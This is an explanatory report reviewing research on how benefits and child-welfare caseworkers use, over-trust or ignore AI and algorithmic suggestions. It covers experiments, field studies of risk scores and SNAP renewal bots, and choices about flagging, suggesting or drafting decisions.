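Caseworkers also could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Gosciak and colleagues asked them afterwards how many of the suggestions had been correct. The correlation between their estimates and the true number was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often that caseworker had accepted earlier ones. Years of experience made little difference.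 If a manager asks staff whether a tool is reliable, their answers may therefore depend more on their own habits than on the tool's accuracy.

The suggestions also didn't change how long caseworkers took. The median was 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, so they neither saved time nor spent extra time checking.

A benefits office differs from this test in ways that could make the results there better or worse. State eligibility workers have more training in SNAP and cover fewer programmes. They may be harder to mislead, but they also have more correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, although many participants use Google every day at work. An official can check the policy manual, but one with a queue of files may not. The stakes in the test were also low, since no family lost food aid over a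 wrong answer. Although 37 percent of participants failed a question that checked whether they were reading closely, their accuracy was not significantly lower than the others'.

### How accurate a tool has to be before it helps

The table of right and wrong suggestions makes it possible to estimate when a caseworker is better off without the tool. Gosciak and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it needs only their figures. If the tool is right with probability *q*, then

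accuracy with help = *q* × (score after a right suggestion) + (1 − *q*) × (score after a wrong suggestion).

Suggestions break even when the share that are correct, *q*, makes caseworkers' average score with suggestions equal to their score without them. On easy questions, 85.4*q* + 29.7(1 − *q*) = 75, so *q* = 45.3 ÷ 55.7, or about 0.81. The break-even share is about 0.56 on medium questions and 0.17 on hard ones.

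A tool that is right 70 percent of the time raises a caseworker's accuracy on hard questions from 22 percent to about 51 percent, but lowers it on easy questions from 75 percent to about 69 percent. A tool that is right 90 percent of the time improves accuracy on both, by 40 points on hard questions but only about five on easy ones.

These break-even points are rough because they are based on 35 questions, only four of which were easy. The break-even point for easy questions rises to 0.86 among participants who passed the attention check. The gain from right suggestions on easy questions is also statistically significant in only some of the paper's models. If right suggestions don't help on easy questions, a tool that makes any mistakes on them can't break even.

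The way the researchers sorted the questions probably also overstates the distance between the two break-even points, 0.17 and 0.81. They classed questions as easy or hard by how well just 31 unaided caseworkers did on them. Some questions will have landed in the wrong group by luck, which makes people working alone look better on easy questions than they are, and worse on hard ones.

The formula also assumes that people respond to a wrong suggestion the same way whether the tool errs often or rarely. The experiment partly supports this, since caseworkers did not adjust to the chatbot's quality. The assumption might not hold in an office where staff use a tool for months and learn where it fails.

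Even with these doubts, an agency shouldn't judge a tool by a single accuracy figure. Questions that are easy for a chatbot are often easy for people too, so a tool may well exceed 0.81 on them, but the agency has to measure its accuracy on those questions separately. It also has to test the tool the way caseworkers will use it, with open-ended questions. A chatbot for benefits caseworkers from the company Nava answered 85 percent of the study's questions correctly in multiple-choice form and 76 percent when the researchers made them open-ended.

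The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, but an agency would not. If a wrong suggestion tends to deny benefits to people who qualify, and a right one mostly saves the caseworker a phone call, the agency should require accuracy above the break-even level.

### Right suggestions that nobody used

Caseworkers' accuracy improved little once chatbots were right more than about 80 percent of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct suggestions, so that the person does worse than the tool alone. Caseworkers with high-quality chatbots scored 76.3 percent, but would have scored about 98 percent if they had followed every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was never wrong still got only 65 percent right.

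Suppose a tool is right on 85 of 100 questions like the 35 in the table. Going by the averages there, caseworkers would answer about 23 questions wrong despite right suggestions, and about 12 more after wrong suggestions. They would get 65 right, compared with 38 on their own and 85 for the tool. These numbers support the researchers' view that unused right answers are the larger problem.

They think the cause is a lack of trust. In the experiment, caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate did score higher, whatever its real quality. But this follows from the set-up, because even the worst chatbot was right 53 percent of the time, while unaided caseworkers averaged 49 percent. If the chatbot had been less accurate than the caseworkers, trusting it would have lowered their scores.

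A caseworker who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones can use more of the right ones only by accepting more of the wrong ones too. In the example, staff who accepted everything would raise the number of right answers from 65 to 85, but they would catch none of the tool's 15 errors, which would all reach claimants with an official's approval. Training that only tells staff to trust the tool therefore improves accuracy by weakening human review, which is a problem for an agency that has promised it. To improve both accuracy and review, caseworkers need a way to tell which suggestions are wrong. The researchers suggest testing whether word-for-word policy citations and confidence scores would help.

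Underreliance also harms claimants. If a tool correctly flags that a household qualifies for a deduction and the caseworker ignores it, the family gets too little, just as it would if the caseworker accepted a calculation that was too low. An override rate doesn't show whether a caseworker is rejecting good advice or catching mistakes.

### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) appears to contradict these results. Its three experiments in the Netherlands showed no general tendency to defer to an algorithm.

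Participants played members of a school board who had to dismiss one of three new teachers. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told everyone that the score was 95 percent accurate, but they told half the participants that an algorithm had produced it and the other half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants who dismissed that teacher had followed the score over the written evidence.

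Few did, and the source of the score made no consistent difference.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Only the difference among civil servants is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what automation bias would produce. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed them in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused families of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that used nationality to assess risk. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller, at 6.9 against 8.8 percent, and not significant. The researchers therefore interpret the result as a reaction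 to the scandal rather than a lasting distrust of machines.

The two papers are compatible because they compare different things. Gosciak and colleagues compared people given a wrong suggestion with people given none. The Dutch experiments compared people given a machine's advice with people given the same advice from a human expert. Suppose 75 of 100 caseworkers answer a question correctly on their own, but only 30 do so after seeing a wrong answer, whether it comes from a chatbot or a supervisor. The chatbot's wrong answer would lower accuracy by 45 percentage points compared with no advice, but would make no difference compared with the supervisor's.

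The Dutch researchers compared algorithmic advice with a human expert's advice because earlier studies of risk scores in criminal courts had compared algorithmic advice with no advice. Those studies could not show whether people would have responded the same way to any expert's number. The comparison with a human expert is relevant to an agency replacing a policy helpline with a chatbot. An agency that gives a tool to staff who used to work alone should look at the comparison with no advice, because the harm to a claimant is the same whether or not a human adviser could have caused it too.

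The participants also had different evidence in front of them. The Dutch participants only had to compare the score with the written evaluation beside it. The Los Angeles caseworkers saw a question, a few facts about the client and a persuasive wrong answer, and had to rely on memory for anything that contradicted it. Many of their errors on hard questions are not automation bias in the strict sense, because they did not know the rule and had nothing to weigh against the suggestion. Their errors on easy questions fit the term better, because most caseworkers knew the rule when they were not misled.

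The Dutch figures still don't rule out that a score has an effect, because every participant saw one. We can't know how many would have dismissed the same teacher without it.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second and third experiments by giving the teacher with the lowest score a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. They analysed only participants of Dutch descent because they assumed these participants were more likely to stereotype people of Moroccan descent.

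Members of the public followed the low score 12.3 percent of the time when it concerned the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6 percent when it concerned the Dutch one. This is evidence of selective adherence, but not strong evidence, because the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. Most of the gap came from people who thought the score was from consultants. They followed it 12.9 percent of the time for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2 percent for the Dutch one, compared with 11.6 and 10.6 percent among people who thought it was from an algorithm. The sample was too small to establish that the two groups really differed, so the result is no evidence that algorithms make the bias worse, and only modest evidence that people apply it to algorithms at all.

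The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who followed the low score 5 percent of the time for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3 percent for the Dutch teacher. The researchers think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. They also consider that the civil servants may have given the answer that looked best, especially since the invitation came through a panel with links to the government. Without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, the researchers can't separate these explanations or tell how long any extra alertness lasted.

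In a benefits office, averages could hide selective adherence. Suppose a caseworker believes that self-employed people conceal income. The caseworker accepts a tool's high risk score for a self-employed claimant, but looks for an innocent explanation, and finds one, when a salaried claimant gets the same score. The caseworker's overall override rate looks acceptable, but only the salaried claimants are getting a review. Gosciak and colleagues varied the age and sex of their imaginary clients and found no effect on accuracy, with or without suggestions. However, they did not vary ethnicity, and their multiple-choice questions about rules leave less room for suspicion than a judgement about whether someone is telling the truth.

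### Checking what a machine has read

In the Dutch experiments, contrary evidence on the screen seems to have protected people from bad advice, but it gives less protection when the task is tedious. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers. For each of ten tables, workers saw the proposed figure directly above the table and marked it as correct or incorrect.

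The work closely resembles checking a pay stub that software has read, though the subject has nothing to do with benefits. People caught some types of error more often than others.

| Error in the emissions task | Workers who caught it | A similar error in a SNAP case |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or invented digits | 82% | $472 a week instead of $412 |
| Right table, wrong year or category | about 77% | Last year's wages instead of this year's |
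| A figure that breaks the counting rules | 31% | Counting a schoolchild's wages that the rules exclude |

People whose only job was to look for misread figures missed almost one in five, with the source in front of them. They missed more than two in three of the errors that required applying a rule to spot, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A caseworker who only compares the scanned figure with the document will miss this second kind of error, because the figure and the document agree.

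The experiment also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, cites this as evidence of automation bias.

Workers who had to supply the right figure also made fewer false corrections, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68 percent against 66 in a simple comparison, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues accounted for other factors. The extra effort made people less likely to object to any suggestion, right or wrong. In benefits work, an unnecessary query about a correct figure may take a phone call, while an uncorrected error can cost a family part of its food budget every month. The finding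 is therefore more troubling than it looks from accuracy alone, especially for drafted rulings, where a caseworker who disagrees has to rewrite the text.

About a week before the task, some of the workers had filled in a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so it does not show that making people more sceptical would make them better reviewers. In the Los Angeles results, by contrast, trust went with higher scores. The difference is probably due to how often the suggestions were wrong. More than half of the emissions figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so doubt helped, whereas most of the caseworkers saw a chatbot that was nearly always right. Whether an agency wants trusting or doubtful reviewers therefore depends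 on how often its tool is wrong.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy, though at £0.75 it was small. Like the caseworkers in Los Angeles, the workers did not adjust to the quality of the tool. Those who saw three wrong figures in a row at the start treated the next seven in much the same way as those who saw three right ones.

### Experts and public officials

Crowdworkers earn little per task and gain nothing by being careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this has inflated the evidence for automation bias. Nine of the studies it covers found the bias and four did not. In those four, experts worked on tasks from their own field, and three other studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found only weak effects. The Los Angeles experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since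 its participants knew the programme they were answering questions about. But they had nothing at stake, and the studies of experts don't show whether knowledge or responsibility made the difference.

Recent evidence on public servants comes mostly from outside the benefits system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training or experience may have made them harder to mislead, but it did not make them noticeably more willing to use good advice. This matches the underreliance in Los Angeles, in a very different population. However, cadets are still in training and don't decide benefits cases.

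Judges have real authority and decide real cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a tool that assesses defendants before trial, 70 percent of the time. Several other recent studies in the review also report that judges often override such tools. So officials with the authority to override a tool do use it, at least where the decision has traditionally been theirs and carries their name.

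Frequent overrides do not mean better decisions. In a study of 62 judges that the same review covers, only some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges seem to have been better than the others at picking out what mattered from information the algorithm did not use. This suggests that reviewers at a benefits agency can add something when they have evidence the tool lacks, such as a phone call with the employer or a letter at the back of the file. A caseworker with only the tool's information has to judge it better than the tool does, and few caseworkers in Los Angeles could have done that.

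### Whether the wording matters

No published experiment seems to have shown one group of officials an output labeled a "recommendation" and another group the same output labeled a "decision." Agencies rely a good deal on the word "recommendation" without direct evidence that it changes how carefully anyone reviews a case. Research on similar wording choices suggests that the sentence caseworkers see on screen matters more than the term used in the policy document.

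The most relevant experiment is in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. Some participants got advice from an AI deliberately biased to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

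Participants saw that advice in one of two forms. Some read an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag only when the model had marked the call for risk of violence. Both forms count as recommendations, since the participant still decided what to do.

Without AI advice, participants showed no measurable racial or religious bias. When clinicians received instructions from the biased model, the odds that they would call the police were about 1.5 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and about 1.5 times as high for a Muslim as for a man whose religion the summary did not mention. Medical expertise did little to prevent this, and people without it were affected at least as much. When participants received flags from the same model instead, neither group showed a significant bias. Participants did not need a prejudice of their own to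 take on the tool's bias, so this is a different problem from selective adherence.

Flags weaken good advice as well as bad. When the model was unbiased, a suggestion to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by about 2.7 when given as an instruction and by about 1.6 when given as a flag. Among non-experts, the flag had no significant effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found something similar in an experiment on medical emergencies. Experts who received both a summary of the relevant information and a recommendation made better decisions than those without AI support, while the summary alone made no significant difference. Whether the stronger influence of an instruction helps depends on how often the tool is right.

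The phrasing of an AI recommendation does not always matter. In *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024), it had no significant effect on hiring managers, possibly because they also had other information about the candidates, which drew their attention away from the phrasing. If so, phrasing should matter most where caseworkers see little besides the AI's output.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that calling an output a recommendation leaves the caseworker free to reject it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker for whom a mistake is personally worse if it went against the algorithm's advice. A caseworker who wrongly overrides a tool may have to explain why, while one who wrongly agrees with it can cite its advice.

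Suppose a caseworker thinks that wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one are equally bad, and counts each as a loss of 1. Without any advice, the caseworker should pay whenever the claimant is more likely than not to qualify. Now suppose a tool recommends refusal, and a mistake made against its advice adds a further loss of 1 for the caseworker. If the chance that the claimant qualifies is *p*, refusing has an expected loss of *p*, and paying has an expected loss of 2(1 − *p*). Paying is now the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. A caseworker who is 60 percent sure that a family qualifies will therefore refuse the claim, without being lazy or believing that the tool is right. Whatever the agency calls the output, the threshold will stay at two-thirds for as long as managers treat a mistaken override as worse than a mistaken agreement.

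## What happened in agencies where caseworkers kept the final say

Field studies follow caseworkers who, unlike participants in experiments, have supervisors, queues and clients who come back next month. Researchers can seldom count the errors directly in these studies, so they usually compare cases where staff had a tool with cases where they did not, looking at what staff did and what happened to people afterwards.

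### A forecast that sent help to the wrong people

In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers at the public employment service advise unemployed people, schedule meetings with them, assign them to training programmes, set how many jobs they have to apply for and impose sanctions. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed an experiment there with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014.

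After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded impressions of the jobseeker's motivation and job search, and guessed how long they would be out of work. Software combined the impressions with administrative records to make its own forecast. For a random half of the cases, the caseworker then saw the forecast on a colour-coded barometer.

The canton wanted its staff to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early, but caseworkers gave the extra help to people with good prospects. When the tool forecast 90 days or less of unemployment, seeing the forecast made a caseworker about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. Seeing a long forecast made almost no difference. People with short forecasts were also about 7 percentage points more likely to find work within three months if their caseworker saw the forecast, and their later earnings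 were no lower.

The forecasts were also poor. They explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own guesses. If one person's forecast was 100 days longer than another's, the first person typically stayed unemployed only about four days longer. About 60 percent of the forecasts pointed the caseworker's guess in the right direction, but caseworkers guessed 82 days too short on average, so a forecast would often have done this just by being longer than the guess.

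Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. Supervisors tracked how quickly people left unemployment and discussed the results with staff. Without a forecast, a long spell could mean a difficult case. With a short forecast on file, it looks like the caseworker's failure. In the researchers' model, the supervisor expects a case to end within a benchmark that is proportional to the forecast. If the caseworker expects a person to need *b* days without extra help, the forecast is *p* days and *κ* is the supervisor's leeway, the share of that time the caseworker has to remove is

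effort needed = 1 − *κp*/*b*.

With no leeway (*κ* = 1), a caseworker who expects someone to need 100 days to find work must cut that time by 20 percent to meet the benchmark if the software forecasts 80 days, but needs no cut if it forecasts 150. The model also predicts that caseworkers will try hardest when they think they can meet the benchmark. A 30-day forecast would seem impossible to meet for someone they expect to need 200 days. The data fit this prediction, since the extra meetings went mainly to people whom both the software and the caseworker expected to find work quickly.

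When the forecast stayed hidden, caseworkers did not hold more meetings with people they themselves expected to find work soon. This is evidence against the more familiar explanation that staff generally prefer easy cases, but it doesn't prove that fear of blame was the cause. The researchers inferred that fear from the pattern of meetings, and their model assumes that supervisors looked at the forecasts.

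An override rate would not have shown any of this, because the software recommended no action that a caseworker could reject. Error scores could have a similar effect in a benefits office. If managers pay the most attention to mistakes in claims that the software scored as safe, caseworkers have a reason to spend more time checking those claims and less time checking the doubtful ones.

### Risk scores in child protection

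Much of the field evidence on risk scores comes from child protection, which is not a benefits programme. Staff there decide whether to investigate a report that a child is being abused or neglected. No eligibility rule settles the answer, and the right choice depends partly on what will happen to the child later. If the agency does not investigate, the family may never learn that anyone reported them, whereas a person refused food aid gets a notice and can contest the refusal.

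The effects on children's safety therefore can't be applied to food aid or unemployment insurance, but we can apply the findings on how trained staff treat a score, a flag or a colour when they can also read the file and are free to disagree. A caseworker whose software ranks claims for review is in much the same position.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, meet to discuss new reports and send an investigator to about 30 percent of the families. For a random set of families, the team could also choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score came from past child welfare records that the team could already read. Teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

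Children whose teams had the tool went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. These teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not reduce injuries by following the score, because they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams without the tool did.

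Judging from their notes, the tool seems to have helped teams by condensing the family's history into a number, which let them pay more attention to what the number left out, such as a recent change in the household. The gains came mainly from complicated reports, including those where staff had said they were unsure. The gaps in harm by race, sex and income also halved, but those estimates are not statistically significant.

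The score in the Colorado trial worked as designed, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what staff do with a faulty one. The county had introduced a 1-to-20 risk score for its child welfare hotline in August 2016. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the software sometimes read zeros instead of a family's real records. They compared the scores hotline workers saw with those the model should have produced.

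Of the 10,946 reports analysed from after the launch, only about 22 percent showed exactly the right score. About 53 percent showed a score that was too low and 24 percent one that was too high, though many of the errors were small. The fault also affected a flag that the county used for children at the highest risk. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged report. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it.

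Workers investigated those reports about as often as the ones with the flag. They also investigated reports with understated scores more often than comparable reports with correct scores. Those investigations more often led to services for the family or to a reopened case, which suggests the workers had good reasons to investigate. The workers could still see the family's correct history in the county's records, and many had learned to read those records before the score existed.

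The hotline workers handled wrong scores better than the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment handled wrong suggestions, but this doesn't prove that they noticed the errors. The fault was not random, so the reports with understated scores may have been more serious in ways that were obvious from the file. Workers who gave the score little weight would also have made the same decisions. They did not ignore the tool altogether, though. After its launch, they investigated 77 percent of the reports in the highest-risk group, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the others, down from 61 percent.

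Caseworkers may have done worse when the flag appeared by mistake. They investigated the 41 reports flagged in error more often than similar reports without the flag, and those investigations less often led to services. With so few reports, the differences could be due to chance. They should still concern agencies that require a supervisor's approval only when staff disagree with the software. If a caseworker needs approval to pay a flagged claim but not to refuse it, wrongly refusing a claim is easier than wrongly paying one.

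### Having a score and being told what to do

Tools often display a number with a category or colour, which makes it hard to know which one staff respond to. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) tried to separate the two in a large county in the western United States that introduced a child welfare risk score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones, so the afternoon meetings served as a comparison. Each score came with one of five risk categories and a colour from green to red. The county did not tell staff what to do at each level.

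Having the tool made only a modest difference. The researchers report that teams investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the remaining ones to a less intrusive assessment. These effects faded after the first months, even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. The staff may have learned what they could from the scores, or they may have kept opening the tool without letting it affect their decisions.

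The result for low-risk families warrants caution. One passage in the paper contradicts its main finding by attributing the overall change to higher investigation rates for low-risk families. The paper describes a before-and-after comparison of morning and afternoon meetings, but according to its discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. Morning and afternoon teams also handled somewhat different reports.

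Haim and Vaithianathan tested the effect of the colours by comparing reports just below and just above each boundary between categories. These families had nearly the same predicted risk but appeared on screen in different categories. Crossing from orange to red made teams more likely to investigate and more likely to choose the formal kind of investigation. Two other boundaries made no clear difference. At the fourth, teams investigated less often when the category rose from "very low" to "low". That makes little sense as a response to risk, and is a reason for some caution about the result for red.

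If the red label did affect caseworkers' decisions, whoever chose a predicted risk of 73 percent as the cutoff was setting policy. A family at 74 percent would have been more likely to get a formal investigation than one at 72 percent, although no manager had decided that it should. A benefits agency that describes its scores as information for staff could also end up making recommendations if its dashboard labels some scores red.

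Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that decisions based on the score alone would have been better on average than the staff's. Grimon and Mills, however, estimate that staff in Colorado probably did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. The two tools are similar, and Vaithianathan helped develop the Colorado one, so the disagreement probably has more to do with how each pair of researchers defined a good decision than with the tools.

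Haim and Vaithianathan asked how well the score and the staff's decisions predicted whether a child would be removed from home. The model had been trained to predict removal, while the staff had to decide whether the current report, which the model did not use, met the legal grounds for an investigation. Grimon and Mills ran a fairer test by using hospital records, which neither the tool nor the staff had produced. However, they had to estimate what the tool would have done alone, because letting it decide was not legally feasible.

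The same problem can arise with a benefits tool trained on overpayments that investigators found. It may be better than caseworkers at predicting what investigators will find, but no better at identifying who qualifies.

### Bots that prepare SNAP renewals

Households have to renew their SNAP benefits periodically. Wroblewska, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Robotic Process Automation in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, studied bots that help with online renewals in Connecticut and Georgia. In both states, the bots fill in the case record and flag mismatches for an eligibility worker, who makes the decision. The bots are not AI, but they leave staff with the similar job of checking work that software has started.

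| | Connecticut | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | February 2021 | November 2020 |
| Preparation for staff | Emails and a written guide | Online training for every eligibility worker |
| Time saved, by workers' own estimates | About 9 minutes a case | 5 to 10 minutes a case |
| Average time to a decision | 10.5 days with the bot, 3.8 without | 4 to 8 days longer with the bot |
| Benefits in the first year | About 10 cents per dollar of cost | More than the cost |

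Some workers in Connecticut thought the bot was a colleague who was leaving work unfinished. Several interviewees manually checked everything it had done, which used up time the bot was supposed to save. One pointed out that when the state finds an error, it usually sends a correction to the worker who last authorised the case. Staff did not know what would happen if the bot had caused the error. Repeating the bot's work was a sensible precaution for workers who might be held responsible for its mistakes.

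Manual data entry was also a form of human review, so an agency that promises review shouldn't treat all of it as waste. One Connecticut worker put the bot's accuracy at "probably 95 plus percent". If it were 95 percent, a worker who approved 100 of its cases unread would pass on errors in about five. But retyping an address that the bot has copied exactly from the form catches no errors. Staff time is better spent checking income, or whether the household's answers are consistent. Georgia's bot helped with this by flagging cases in which, for example, a household had moved but reported the same housing costs.

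Georgia's staff were also wary at first, and one worker feared the bot would review employees' work. The state trained everyone before the launch and later showed staff accuracy figures for cases the bot had worked on. Workers said trust grew and fewer colleagues double-checked the bot's work. Within six months, the bot was handling nearly three-quarters of the renewals that did not need an interview.

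Better training is a plausible reason for the difference between the states, but two case studies aren't enough to establish it. Georgia also maintained its bot in-house and ran 150 copies of it, while Connecticut depended on a contractor and had three. One Connecticut interviewee thought that staff would have distrusted the bot however well the state had trained them. The number of days to a decision isn't clear evidence either, because it includes time that cases spent waiting in a queue or for a client's documents, and because both states introduced their bots during the pandemic.

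The bot's cases in Georgia had a payment error rate of 4.5 percent, against 18.4 percent in the state's overall quality control sample, but this comparison favors the bot. The overall sample included new applications and changes of circumstances, while the bot's cases were renewals, mostly of a simple type that needed no interview. Much of the estimated financial benefit depends on this comparison.

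Trusting the bot also did not prevent problems. Two of the three Georgia workers interviewed said that it sometimes overwrote their updates. State officials replied that the new information was different but not wrong, such as when a form gives a shop's name and a wage database gives its parent company's. Two workers also said that about one in ten cases never returned to a worker's queue after the bot finished. Even careful staff could not review a case they didn't know was waiting, so the household's benefits could be late.

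### A chatbot that staff had to remember to use

Staff can easily leave a chatbot closed, unlike a bot that works on a case before it reaches them. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's benefits chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. These caseworkers, too, only advise clients. The chatbot drew its answers from sources Nava had checked in advance, and it linked to them.

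About 65 percent of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use declined during the pilot and differed between sites. The heaviest users worked where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging them to use the tool, and colleagues helped one another. Sites that dealt with clients quickly at intake used it more than those that managed long-term cases.

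Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some of the reasons caseworkers stopped using the chatbot or never started. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others already knew the answer, or found it faster to give the client a phone number. The chatbot covered state and federal programmes but could not list nearby shelters or hotlines. Caseworkers also worried about passing on outdated rules, and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated.

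Several of these are good reasons. A caseworker who knows the local shelter's number gains nothing from asking a chatbot that doesn't have it. But a caseworker who feels sure of a rule and is wrong won't ask either, so the chatbot can't correct the mistake. The accuracy gains in the Los Angeles experiment, where suggestions appeared automatically, therefore poorly predict what an agency will gain from a tool that staff have to open themselves.

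Low use also limits the harm from wrong answers, at least at first, because a chatbot that staff consult once a week cannot mislead them often. That would change if an agency made the chatbot part of every case, and the agency would need to know how well staff catch its errors, which a count of questions does not measure.

### What pushed staff towards the software or away from it

Local knowledge, workload and supervision all affected what staff did, sometimes in conflicting ways. These cases don't support the idea that staff simply obey software, or that having a person in charge is enough to catch its errors.

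Workers' local knowledge protected people best when it covered what the software had got wrong. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could quickly look up the family's real history. The caseworkers in Fribourg had met each job seeker, and their guesses were better than the software's forecasts, yet they still changed their behaviour when they saw a forecast. A caseworker who knows more than the software may still have a reason to act on its number, which limits how much that knowledge helps the client.

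A heavy workload can make software more or less useful. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams had about 15 minutes for each report. A score that summarizes a long record could leave them more time for the new allegation, and roughly that seems to have happened in Colorado. In Connecticut, staff who did not trust the bot had to check its work as well as do their own.

Flags also shift staff time from some cases to others. When Allegheny's workers investigated more of the highest-risk reports, they investigated fewer of the rest. A benefits office with a fixed number of staff faces the same trade-off, and claims with errors that its software fails to flag are among those that get less attention.

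Supervision had the most varied effects. Allegheny's workers may have gone along with mistaken flags because they had to ask a supervisor before dismissing one. In Connecticut, staff repeated the bot's work because they might be corrected for its errors. In Fribourg, supervisors could hold a short forecast against a caseworker, so caseworkers put more effort into the cases that would look worst if they went on too long. An agency that wants to know how its own staff will respond to AI recommendations could start by asking them which kind of mistake gets them into trouble.

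## Choosing what the AI may do and arranging the human review

Screens, queues and supervisors all influence how staff review AI outputs, and an agency has some control over all three. It has to choose which outputs the AI may produce and what an official must do before an output takes effect. The choice of outputs comes first because it determines how much work a proper review takes.

### Flag, suggest, draft or approve

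Suppose a man claims unemployment benefit and says his employer dismissed him, but the employer says he quit. Software that has read both statements could flag that they give different last days of work. It could also suggest that he probably quit, or draft the whole refusal. An agency could also let the software approve claims that look safe and send the rest, including his, to a caseworker to decide.

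| What the AI may do | What the agency gains | What happens if it is wrong and nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a conflict or a gap | Staff find problems sooner | A problem without a flag gets less attention |
| Suggest an answer | Help with rules that staff don't know | The claimant gets the wrong outcome |
| Draft the ruling | Hours of reading and writing | The claimant gets the wrong outcome, with persuasive reasons |
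| Approve alone and refer possible denials | A shorter queue | Someone who isn't entitled gets paid |

Flags leave the most to the caseworker, who still has to find out why the dates differ. Suggestions are safer for questions about rules, because the caseworker can look the rule up. Whether the man quit is partly a question of whom to believe, which the caseworker can't look up in a manual. A drafted refusal contains the same judgement as a suggestion, along with two pages of reasons for it.

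The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net* describes an option in between, an AI assistant that could build a timeline of events, flag conflicting information, cite the relevant law and link to the case documents. The caseworker would get much of the help with reading but no recommended outcome to defer to. This may help less than it sounds, since a summary without a recommendation made no significant difference to experts' decisions in the medical emergency experiment. A timeline can also omit an important email.

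An agency can keep AI out of the judgement altogether. Members of the Social Security Tribunal of Canada, which hears benefits appeals, do not use AI to analyse evidence or make decisions, according to *The Social Security Tribunal's use of AI*.

### Wisconsin's tool could only release claims

Automatic approval is appealing because nobody loses a benefit through the software alone. Wisconsin's Department of Workforce Development tried something close to it during the pandemic. When the department can't verify part of an unemployment claim, it places a hold on the claim, which can't proceed until an employee removes the hold or denies the claim. By 28 November 2020, 98,915 holds were waiting for review, on claims from 65,348 people.

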